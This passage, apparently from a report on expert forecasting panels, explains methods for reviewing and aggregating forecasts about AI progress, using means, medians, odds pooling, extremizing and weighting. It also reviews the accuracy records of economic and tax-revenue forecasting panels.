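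*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper written after the RAND studies, argues that people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The Millennium Prize question involves both. Nobody knew in 2025 whether an AI system would find a proof within two years, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's published two-year rule all but excluded a "Yes" by the end of 2027. Mayland put the chance at 2%. A member who said 20% because they had not read the rules would have made an avoidable mistake, whether or not an AI system found a proof.

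Reviewing only the misses would overlook forecasts that were accurate by luck. Someone who forecast 9 hours because they misread the question would escape review if the record turned out to be 9 hours. The organiser should choose some accurate forecasts at random and examine their reasons as closely as those behind the misses. Reviewers should read the rationales and record which ones they find convincing before they learn the outcomes, since almost any argument seems more convincing once its conclusion has come true.

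After the review, the organiser should test the diagnosis by using it to forecast. If reviewers conclude that members rely on outdated doubling times, they can apply the faster rate to the panel's open questions and publish the adjusted numbers beside the originals. If the adjusted numbers aren't closer to the outcomes than the originals when those questions resolve, the diagnosis was probably wrong, even if it explained the first miss well.

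## Combining the answers into one forecast

Suppose an organiser asks five panel members how likely it is that an AI system will score above 75% on a benchmark by the end of next year, and they answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Depending on the formula used to combine these answers, the panel's forecast could be 31%, 20% or 16%. The organiser therefore has to publish the formula before the first wave, or readers will wonder whether the organiser chose it to get a preferred result.

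### Negotiating a number or calculating one

The organiser could instead ask the five to talk until they agree. Baret, Révai and colleagues call this behavioural aggregation in a chapter on how an OECD project collects experts' judgements of AI. In mathematical aggregation, a formula combines the separate answers. Discussion can lead members who know little about the question to move towards those who know more, but it can also lead them to give in to whoever is most confident. The five might settle on 10% or on 60%, and nobody could work out why from their original answers. Formulas are also easier to test, because an organiser can apply a different one to old forecasts years later and see whether it would have done better, whereas a discussion can't be rerun.

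The OECD project mainly asked computer scientists what AI could already do. In 2016, a group met for two days to judge whether AI could answer 113 questions from a test of adult skills, and whether it could five years later. In later studies, experts rated AI in an online survey and then discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting. Several explained in the meeting how they would change their answers, and the project invited the experts to revise their ratings afterwards, but they didn't go back to the survey. The project then had to supplement the calculated result with what the experts had said. A forecasting panel can avoid this by having members enter their revised forecasts before the meeting ends.

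Baret and colleagues recommend discussion for small groups and complicated questions, and formulas for large groups and long lists of questions. LEAP has hundreds of members, so it has little choice but to use a formula. Discussion is still useful for settling what a question means, and a formula can combine the answers afterwards.

### Means, medians and odds

For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the mean is their sum divided by n, and the median is the middle one. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts, here one at each end. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and then combines them:

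o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o/(1 + o).

Taking the geometric mean of the members' odds is the same as averaging their forecasts on the logit scale described earlier. The five members' odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. Their geometric mean is 0.330, or a probability of 24.8%. Extremizing pushes a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a factor a. With a = 1.5, the odds fall to 0.189 and the probability to 15.9%.

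| Method | Pooled forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31.0% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Median | 20.0% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 23.3% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24.8% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 15.9% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

One outcome can't show which method is better, because the highest forecast scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it doesn't. Over many similar questions, the best method is the one whose forecasts are closest to the true chances. Extremizing the geometric mean lowers this forecast from 24.8% to 15.9%, which would improve the expected score only if the true chance were below 20.4%, the midpoint.

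By Page's identity, the mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the members' average score. The other methods can score worse than that average. If the event happens, the five members' average score is 0.55, and all the other methods in the table score worse.

One strange answer barely affects the median. If the member who said 80% had said 99%, the mean would rise to 34.8% and the median would stay at 20%. This helps if the member misread the question but hurts if the member knows something the others don't. When a question has several possible answers, their medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three members divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 70%. LEAP therefore reports averages for such questions.

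For quantities with no upper limit, such as time horizons, the mean can be very unstable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found in a large set of expert forecasts that very large errors were much more common than a normal distribution would imply. His simulations show that averages of such numbers may never stabilise, however many experts the organiser adds. If four members forecast 2.5, 3, 3.4 and 4 hours and a fifth types 900 instead of 9, the mean jumps from 4.4 hours to 183.

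The geometric mean of odds has the separate advantage of handling shared news consistently. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Every member should double their odds, which also doubles the geometric mean of odds, from 0.330 to 0.660 (a probability of 39.7%). An organiser who trusted the members to update properly could make that adjustment between waves without asking them. The adjustment doesn't work with the mean, because doubling the odds of the pooled 31% gives 47.3%, while averaging the members' new forecasts gives 41.4%.

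The geometric mean's weakness is its sensitivity to extreme answers. If the member who said 5% had said 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 24.8% to 13.0%, while the arithmetic mean would fall by only one point. A single answer of 0% would make the whole panel's forecast zero. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) dealt with a similar problem by replacing 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%. Those limits are reasonable for elections and treaties but far too coarse for a question about human extinction.

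The same study compared ways of combining forecasts from four years of the IARPA geopolitical tournament. It split forecasters' errors into bias, random noise and missing information, and found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does little to combine the different information that forecasters have.

### When extremizing helps

Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each of two forecasters sees a clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Both clues point to "yes", so both forecasters say 80%. If the clues are independent, the event is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 94% likely, and an average of 80% is too cautious. If both saw the same clue, 80% is right. If they saw the same clue and it is less reliable than they think, even 80% is too high. The table compares the expected Brier scores of the two possible pooled forecasts:

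| What the two forecasters rely on | True chance | Score for 80% | Score for 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clues | 94% | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| The same clue | 80% | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| The same clue, which both overrate | 60% | 0.280 | 0.356 |

Extremizing improves the combined forecast when members hold different pieces of evidence and makes it worse when they share a bias. The organiser can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone, and has to use the rationales or past results.

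Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the formula

t(p) = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which is equivalent to multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 1.5, it turns the five members' mean of 31% into 23.1% and their median of 20% into 11.1%. One of the two reasons in the title is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. If the right answer is 99%, a careless member can be far too low but hardly too high, so errors drag the mean towards the middle. The median largely escapes this, and Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median as well.

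Their explanation is that sensible forecasters hold back from extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. Each may be right to say 60% on the evidence they have, but someone who had seen everyone's evidence could be much more confident. If holding back multiplies each member's log odds by a fraction c, the organiser can undo it with a factor of a = 1/c. Only this second effect influences the median, so comparing the best factor for the median with the best factor for the mean shows how much each effect matters.

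The right factor depends on how much evidence members share. If they all start from 50% and have completely separate evidence, the correct method is to add their log odds rather than average them, which means a = n. For the five members, that gives a forecast of 0.4%. If they all have the same evidence and differ only through noise, a should be 1, which gives 24.8%. The five forecasts alone are not enough to determine where in this range the panel's forecast should fall.

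The starting point matters too. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the adjustment should strictly push a forecast away from the prior probability, the figure people would give before seeing any specific evidence, and not simply towards the nearest extreme. If L is the members' average log odds and L₀ is the log odds of the prior, the adjusted value is

L₀ + a(L − L₀).

With a prior of 50%, L₀ is zero and the five members' forecast falls from 24.8% to 15.9%, as before. But if events like this normally happen 10% of the time, a forecast of 24.8% means the members have found evidence in favour, and the same factor of 1.5 raises it to 36.2%. For a new AI benchmark, people can disagree about the prior, and so about whether to raise or lower the forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the argument to averages of amounts, such as benchmark scores, which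 should move away from the usual average for such amounts.

Extremizing has good theoretical and practical support outside AI. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging well-calibrated probabilities produces a poorly calibrated forecast, as in the example of the independent clues. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built an extremizing method with a single adjustable number. It improved the pooled forecast when they applied it to predictions by more than 1,300 people on geopolitical questions. But Baron and colleagues have also found cases in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because members were already overconfident.

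The case for extremizing is weaker on AI panels because their members share much of their evidence. A Delphi round in which members exchange reasons weakens it further by spreading the evidence they didn't already share. If Todd is right that most forecasters have been underestimating progress, extremizing would also make that bias worse on questions like the one in the example. If the true chance were 35%, the error would grow from 10 points to 19.

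The organiser is also free to choose the factor, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises as an objection. An organiser who tries many factors on twenty resolved questions will nearly always find one that beats the plain average on those twenty. A fair test fixes the factor first and then applies it to questions that are still open. Until an AI panel has passed such a test, the organiser should not extremize the headline forecast, but can publish an extremized version beside it.

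### Why accuracy weights need a long record

Giving more weight to members with better records sounds like an obvious improvement. A common formula makes each weight inversely proportional to the member's average past error, Mᵢ:

wᵢ = (1/Mᵢ)/(1/M₁ + … + 1/Mₙ).

The pooled forecast is then the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all members. Suppose the member who said 80% has an average Brier score of 0.10 and the other four each average 0.20. That member's weight rises from a fifth to a third, and the pooled forecast rises from 31% to 39.2%.

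However, distinguishing skill from luck takes a long time. Suppose panel members forecast a series of independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Member A knows this and always says 70%, while member B always says 50%. On each question, A scores 0.16 better than B if the event happens and 0.24 worse if it doesn't. A's average advantage per question is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. After ten questions, B is still ahead 15% of the time and tied with A another 20% of the time. A's expected lead doesn't reach twice its standard error until 84 questions. If B says 60% instead, a more realistic gap between two serious forecasters, it takes 336 questions.

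LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it needs about five years to ask 336, and many of its questions resolve in 2030 or 2040. AI questions also aren't independent of each other. In a year of rapid progress, members who always expect rapid progress will do well on nearly every benchmark. Weighting members by their accuracy that year would reward this outlook, and the panel would forecast faster progress just as the evidence for it became public.

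Even panels with long records gain little from weighting their members' forecasts. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's panel. Some schemes beat the simple average for some variables and periods, but the researchers warned against expecting the gains to last. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) explains more generally that simple averages tend to do better because complex methods need more data than human experts usually supply.

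An organiser can build a record faster by testing experts on "seed" questions, whose answers will soon be known, and weighting the experts by their results. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that ranking experts may alienate them. In AI, someone who is good at predicting next month's benchmark scores may also not be good at predicting 2030. An organiser using accuracy weights should start with equal weights and move towards the calculated ones only as questions resolve. In the example, moving halfway gives 35.1%.

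### Asking members to predict one another

A different method needs no track record. Each member gives a forecast, pᵢ, and also predicts the average forecast of the others, mᵢ. Suppose every forecast mixes a shared estimate s, which everyone has seen, with a private estimate, and gives the private one a weight of w. In a large panel, if the private estimates are right on average, they average out to the correct answer, x. The average forecast is then

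p̄ = (1 − w)s + wx.

Members don't know the others' private estimates, so their best guess is that these average whatever they themselves believe, which is pᵢ. Each therefore predicts (1 − w)s + wpᵢ for the group. Averaging those predictions and subtracting them from p̄ leaves w(x − p̄), so

x = p̄ + (p̄ − m̄)/w.

If the group's average forecast is higher than members predicted, their private evidence must support a higher forecast, and the average hasn't moved far enough. Suppose the five members thought on average that the others would say 26%. Their actual mean was 31%, so the corrected forecast is 36% if w is 1 and 41% if w is 0.5. Since w is unknown, the cautious choice is 1, which makes the smallest correction.

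Another version gives more weight to members who accurately predict the group's answers, which the organiser can check as soon as the wave closes. But a member can know colleagues' opinions well and still know little about AI. Neither version corrects a bias shared by all members' private estimates. LEAP's scenario question asked only for a prediction of the panel's vote, so the institute can't use it for either version. The fix titotal proposed, also asking members for their own probabilities, would supply both numbers.

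### Combining whole distributions

When members forecast an amount, the organiser has to combine entire distributions. Let Fᵢ(x) be member i's probability that the outcome will be at or below x, and Qᵢ(u) the value that the member expects the outcome to stay below with probability u. The organiser can average the probabilities at each value, or the values at each probability:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x))/n, or Q(u) = (Q₁(u) + … + Qₙ(u))/n.

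To continue the example, suppose each of the five members has a normal distribution for the benchmark score with a standard deviation of 10 points, ignoring the limit of 100%. For their chances of a score above 75% to be 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, their central forecasts must be about 59%, 62%, 67%, 72% and 83%. The two methods then give these results:

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
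|---|---|---|
| Chance of a score above 75% | 31% | 26% |
| Middle half of the distribution | 59% to 78% | 62% to 75% |
| Chance of a score above 90% | 6.2% | 1.6% |

Averaging members' probabilities produces a wider distribution than averaging their quantiles, because it includes the disagreement between members. Averaging quantiles produces a distribution exactly as wide as each member's own. The difference is greatest in the tails, where the chance of a score above 90% is almost four times as high when probabilities are averaged. The extra width makes the pooled range too wide if members' own ranges are about right, but partly corrects the error if their ranges are too narrow, as experts' often are. An organiser can check whether the pooled distribution has the right width by counting how many outcomes fall within its middle half, which should contain about half of them.

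LEAP averages its experts' probabilities. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% forecasts, then combine the curves using the same weights as in the rest of their analysis. They did this to show the full range of the panel's opinion. They warn that the method requires guessing the shape of the tails and doesn't necessarily produce the most accurate forecast.

The combined distribution can be split into two parts. If member i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then

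total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The first part is members' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. For the five members, these are 100 and 76, so 57% of the variance is within forecasters and 43% is between them. Across LEAP's first three waves, the split was 49% to 51%, so the pooled distribution was about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

The split varies between questions. Disagreement between forecasters accounted for 59% of the variance on AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2030, and 47% on self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips that year. This could help an organiser decide how to use members' time. A second round is more likely to be worthwhile when most of the variance is between forecasters, because some members are then confident of things that others confidently reject. When most of it is within forecasters, members agree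 that the outcome is uncertain, and exchanging reasons may not help much.

### What a headline median hides

The experts' median forecast was that workers would use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of LEAP's pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, so the panel gave even odds that the answer would fall outside that range. Murphy and colleagues also report the medians of the experts' 25th-percentile forecasts (9%) and 75th-percentile forecasts (28%). The range between these medians is about 30% narrower than the pooled range, and it understates the panel's uncertainty because it leaves out most of the disagreement between experts.

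A median can hide wide disagreement, even about the direction of change. The median forecast for white-collar jobs was 2% growth by 2030, but the lower quartile was −4%, so at least a quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. On FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, but 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90%, and a quarter expected 60% or less.

An organiser can report most of this in one sentence: "The median expert expects 2% growth, but a quarter expect a fall of 4% or more." A chart of all the individual forecasts would also show whether they form two separate clusters, which quartiles may not reveal.

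### The argument over LEAP's fifth wave

A median also doesn't show what panel members think the event would mean. On 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting.

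Good Judgment complained that the post had left out the full report's explanation of why an early date might mean little. Many respondents had written that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitics. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. One respondent pointed out that, with new systems taking the test every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance. For example, if twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

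The institute did report the dates correctly in its blog post, and it said in the same paragraph that the significance of the achievement "is debated". It also included the caveats in the accompanying report. The superforecasters' date was the earliest of the three, so "bullish" is a fair description of it, but many readers would take the word to mean that superforecasters expected AI to become better than them at forecasting in general.

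AI may have improved faster than even the earliest of those dates implied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, but found no clear evidence that they had surpassed them. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in the autumn, which would address the complaint about the old human score.

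The blog post could have avoided the argument by giving the main reason along with the date: "The median superforecaster expects AI to beat our benchmark by 2028, but many doubt that this would make it the better forecaster."

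## How standing panels have performed in economics and public budgeting

Economic panels have decades of resolved forecasts, while AI panels have few so far. The best-documented records in the United States are those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that collects forecasts from about 50 private-sector forecasters and calls their average the consensus. Governments also run panels to forecast tax revenue, and the members often negotiate a single number for the budget.

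### Accuracy by variable and horizon

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1997) examined twenty years of Blue Chip forecasts of output growth and found that the consensus average beat virtually every individual forecaster. Page's identity doesn't guarantee this result, because it allows some members to beat the average year after year.

Simple statistical formulas are harder to beat. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the survey's forecasts with those of two formulas, using only data that members could have seen at the time. One formula, the no-change forecast, repeats the previous quarter's value. The other, an autoregression, predicts a series from its own past values. The table gives the survey's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage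 points, and the ratio of that error to each formula's error. A ratio below 1 means the survey was more accurate.

| Forecast | Horizon | Survey's error | Ratio to no-change | Ratio to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Current quarter | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Output growth | Four quarters ahead | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Inflation | Current quarter | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Inflation | Four quarters ahead | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
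| Unemployment | Current quarter | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Unemployment | Four quarters ahead | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Current quarter | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Four quarters ahead | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The results cover 1985 to 2007, or 1993 to 2007 for Treasury yields. A year ahead, the survey predicted unemployment clearly better than both formulas, the autoregression and the no-change forecast. It was no better than the autoregression on growth, and no better than the no-change forecast on Treasury yields. The survey's large lead over the no-change forecast of growth is weak evidence of the economists' skill, because quarterly growth varies so much that the last quarter's figure is a poor guide to the next.

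Some of the survey's advantage also comes from fresher data. Members answer in the middle of a quarter, when they already know the first month's unemployment rate. When Stark gave the autoregression the monthly figures too, the survey's lead on current-quarter unemployment shrank from 40% to 15%. Its 15% lead on next quarter's Treasury yields disappeared. A trend baseline for an AI panel should likewise include every record published before the wave closes, or members will get credit for having newer data.

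The survey's measured error also depends on the choice of outcome data. Its error for current-quarter growth was 1.40 points against the first published figures and 1.92 against the figures as statisticians had revised them by 2010. The ratios of the survey's error to the formulas' errors changed much less, because the revisions raised the formulas' errors too. When a benchmark's maintainer keeps repairing it, a panel's score relative to a baseline is therefore likely to be more stable than the score alone. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* provides the survey's forecasts, the formulas' forecasts and the outcomes together, which any AI panel could do from its first wave.

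Longer-term forecasts show how much error a whole profession can share. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, regularly compares its economic forecasts with those of Blue Chip and the White House. The table uses data from CBO (2023) and shows errors in five-year forecasts, in percentage points. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average.

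| Five-year forecast | Measure | Blue Chip | CBO | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Average error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Output growth | Root-mean-square error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Consumer price inflation | Average error | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | Root-mean-square error | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Three-month interest rate | Average error | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Three-month interest rate | Root-mean-square error | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

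Interest rates trended downward for decades, and forecasters kept overestimating them. Bias made up 58% of the mean squared error in Blue Chip's interest-rate forecasts (a squared bias of 1.3² = 1.69 out of a mean squared error of 1.7² = 2.89), but only about 1% in its growth forecasts. The same panel made both sets of forecasts and averaged them the same way, yet the interest-rate bias lasted for over thirty years.

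Blue Chip's panel of 50 forecasters wasn't clearly more accurate than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a single well-staffed agency. In 16 comparisons, each was significantly more accurate than the other once, and there was no significant difference in the remaining 14. But CBO can read Blue Chip's published forecasts before it makes its own, so the two aren't independent.

The spread of Blue Chip's forecasts has been a poor guide to their uncertainty. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024) counted how often the outcome fell between the average of the ten lowest forecasts and the average of the ten highest. From 1993 to 2024, the outcome fell in that range in 44% of years for growth, 47% for both unemployment and Treasury yields, and 56% for inflation. If 50 forecasts were spread as widely as a normal distribution of possible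 outcomes, the range would contain the outcome about 84% of the time.

In December 2023, the consensus forecast for economic growth in 2024 was 1.3%, but actual growth was around 2.7%. The forecasts for 2025 were better, and *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026* (Gascon, 2025) called them "rather accurate". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) bases its forecast ranges on past errors rather than on disagreement among forecasters. It forecast growth of 1.9% a year over five years, with a two-thirds chance that the rate would be between 0.6% and 3.1%.

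### Why panels miss recessions

Economic panels do worst when the direction of the economy changes. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found in 2001 that private forecasters had predicted only two of sixty recessions a year ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the count to 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It used data from Consensus Forecasts, a service that polls private economists, and defined a recession as a year in which output fell.

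| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The panels forecast only 13 recessions in April of the year before, but these early warnings were informative. Five of the 13 forecast recessions happened (38%), whereas 12% of all country-years had a recession.

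The IMF's forecasters did about as badly, and their errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the private panels' errors. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a count by an economist named Brigden, who found that the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they occurred.

Part of the failure comes from asking for a single number. Suppose growth will be 3% in a normal year and −2% in a recession, and a forecaster puts the chance of recession at p. The average outcome is

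3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p.

This forecast falls below zero only when p is above 60%. A forecaster who thinks a recession is 40% likely, more than three times the usual rate, will forecast growth of 1%, and An and colleagues would count that as a miss. Averaging across members can also hide a recession. If half the panel expects one next year and the other half expects one the year after, the average forecast for both years is growth of 0.5%.

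Looking only at recession years also makes any forecaster seem too optimistic, because those years turned out badly. The forecast revisions that An and colleagues studied are better evidence of inefficiency, and they show the slow updating described earlier. Across all years, when a panel raised its forecast by one point between October and April, it tended to raise it by another 0.35 points by the next October. The pattern was weaker in recession years, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it was absent.

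A panel's average forecast can lag behind the evidence even when individual members revise too much. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts. If new evidence justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, but only one member in four notices it and raises theirs by 15, the average rises by less than 4 points. Showing the evidence to the whole panel would address the delay, whereas telling everyone to revise more boldly would make the individual overreaction worse.

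An and colleagues consider three explanations for why forecasters missed recessions. Forecasters may lack information, they may lose more reputation from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning, or they may be reluctant to accept news. Excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference, so unpredictable crises can't explain most of the failure. Forecasters also missed strong booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points below actual growth. Weak models or a general reluctance to forecast growth outside the normal range could cause that, but fear of announcing bad news wouldn't.

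Asking economists directly for the probability of a recession avoids the effects of averaging, but their answers can still be poor. *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast* (Rugaber, 2023) reported that 58% of 48 business economists surveyed in February 2023 expected a recession in the United States. Fortune (2023) put the consensus probability at 65% for most of that year. No recession came, and economists raised their growth forecasts by about two percentage points. A 65% forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen, but these economists had much the same data and models, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

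Changes in productivity growth are a closer parallel to a change in the pace of AI progress. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year for 25 years, then by about 1.5% a year from 1974. Growth rose to more than 3% in 1997 and fell to 1.4% from 2006. CBO reports that forecasters in the 1970s mostly expected the old trend to continue, and that forecasters in the late 1990s took several years to recognise the new one. Someone who kept forecasting 2.8% growth while productivity grew by 1.5% would have overestimated the level of productivity by almost 7% after five years.

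Noise explains much of the delay. If annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 1.3-point fall in the trend would take more than five years of data to reach twice its standard error. A panel that reacted to every bad year would catch the change sooner but also report many changes that never happened.

### Forecasting for reputation and attention

Professional forecasters also have reasons to publish something other than their best estimate. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes two. The first is that forecasters want clients to believe they have good private information. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own evidence points to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume honesty will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%, and that evidence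 will look poor if growth is 3%, as the forecaster expects. If the forecaster publishes 2.5% instead, clients will infer that the evidence pointed to 3%, which matches the expected outcome. The forecaster therefore has a reason to move towards the common view.

Clients may learn to expect this shading and correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecasts are then no longer shaded on average but are imprecise, so readers lose some of the private information they wanted from the panel.

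The second reason is that contests that reward only the winner push forecasters to make different predictions. In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters all have the same information. Some clients value accuracy over many years, while others hire whoever did best last time. In an extreme case, only the last result matters, and 100 forecasters compete for a prize that the winners share. Growth has a 30% chance of being 1%, a 60% chance of being 2%, and a 10% chance of being 3%. If all the forecasters predict 2%, each has a 60% chance of winning one hundredth of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 10% chance of winning all of it.

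People will keep switching until 30 say 1%, 60 say 2% and 10 say 3%. Each then expects one hundredth of the prize and can't gain by switching again. The spread of forecasts matches the probabilities, although everyone believes the same thing. The average forecast is 1.8%, which is also the average outcome. Strategic disagreement can make individual forecasts worse while barely affecting the pooled forecast, which may help explain why the Blue Chip consensus beat almost everyone.

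Blue Chip's record partly supports this model. Many of its forecasters regularly and deliberately stayed far from the consensus, and those whose pay depended most on publicity were the furthest from it. But the St. Louis Fed's counts show that the forecasts usually cover much less than the full range of outcomes, so most forecasters can't be competing only for attention.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont used *Business Week*'s annual survey and found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the sample covered 118 economists and 15 models between 1971 and 1992. Each extra ten years of experience moved a forecast of output growth another 0.22 points away from the consensus, a sizeable shift when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

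The same test gave contradictory results on another panel. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) attributes the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work. The most likely difference is anonymity. *Business Week* printed forecasters' names beside their numbers, while the Philadelphia Fed identifies individual forecasts only by code, so its forecasters can't win publicity with a bold forecast.

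Comparing two surveys can't isolate the effect of anonymity as random assignment would, because different people may join each one. Anonymity also can't stop members from submitting a number they have already given to clients. But it takes the organiser little effort and removes one motive for both herding and showmanship. An AI panel that publishes the names of its prize winners would restore some of the motive for showmanship. It could instead reward accuracy over many questions and let members see their own scores in private.

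### Agreeing on tax revenue

Governments need a revenue forecast before they can write a budget, and the errors are large. U.S. federal revenue in fiscal 2025 was $334 billion (6%) higher than CBO had projected in June 2024, which was about its average error for a budget year (CBO, 2026). Customs duties, which depend heavily on policy decisions, accounted for $118 billion of the gap, or roughly a third.

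Many American states use consensus revenue estimating, in which officials who answer to different politicians agree on one forecast. In Michigan, the governor's administration and the fiscal agencies of both legislative chambers meet in January and May. They hear economic forecasts, discuss their separate revenue estimates, and must all accept the final number. Florida's conference also requires unanimity, and its participants come from the governor's office, both chambers and the legislature's economic research office.

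These conferences share most features of a standing panel, but their members negotiate the forecast, and each can veto it. The veto prevents one side from imposing a convenient number, but it doesn't help when all sides prefer a forecast biased in the same direction. Before an election, the governor and legislators may all prefer an optimistic forecast that avoids spending cuts. At other times they may all prefer a low one, because a surplus causes them less trouble than a midyear shortfall.

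Germany's Working Party on Tax Revenue Estimates, founded in 1955, includes more outsiders. It meets every spring and autumn. The federal finance ministry chairs it, and the other members come from the economics ministry, the central bank, the statistical office, the Council of Economic Experts, leading research institutes, the state finance ministries and the associations of local governments. The finance ministry, the central bank, the institutes and the Council bring their own estimates for each tax. Members then discuss the taxes one at a time until they agree.

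The panel's weak point is that its members all start from the federal government's economic forecast. If the government expects taxable incomes to be 1% higher than they turn out, and revenue rises in proportion, every member's estimate will be about 1% too high. Discussion among more institutes can improve the estimates of how revenue responds to the economy, but it doesn't remove the error in the government's forecast.

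### Do agreement and independence help?

Evidence on the American states is mixed. Stuart Bretschneider and colleagues (1989) found that forecasts of state sales taxes were more accurate where competing agencies made independent forecasts and had a formal procedure for combining them. In a 2014 study of Indiana, John Mikesell and Justin Ross put more emphasis on political acceptance. Once rivals accept one revenue figure, they can argue about taxes and spending instead of the forecast, which is valuable even if the figure is no more accurate.

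Consensus forecasting didn't protect states from errors at economic turning points. The Pew Center on the States and the Rockefeller Institute reported in 2011 that half the states had overestimated their revenue for fiscal 2009 by more than 10%. Officials in a conference usually read the same national forecasts, which had missed the recession.

In *Revenue Forecasting Practices* (2010), Thiess Buettner and Björn Kauder compared government revenue forecasts in twelve wealthy countries. Average errors were small in most countries, but the spread of errors differed greatly between them. Uncertainty about the economy explained most of the difference. The timing of the forecasts and reliance on taxes that are hard to predict, such as those on company profits, also mattered. After allowing for these factors, they found that forecasts were more accurate where forecasters were more independent of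 the government.

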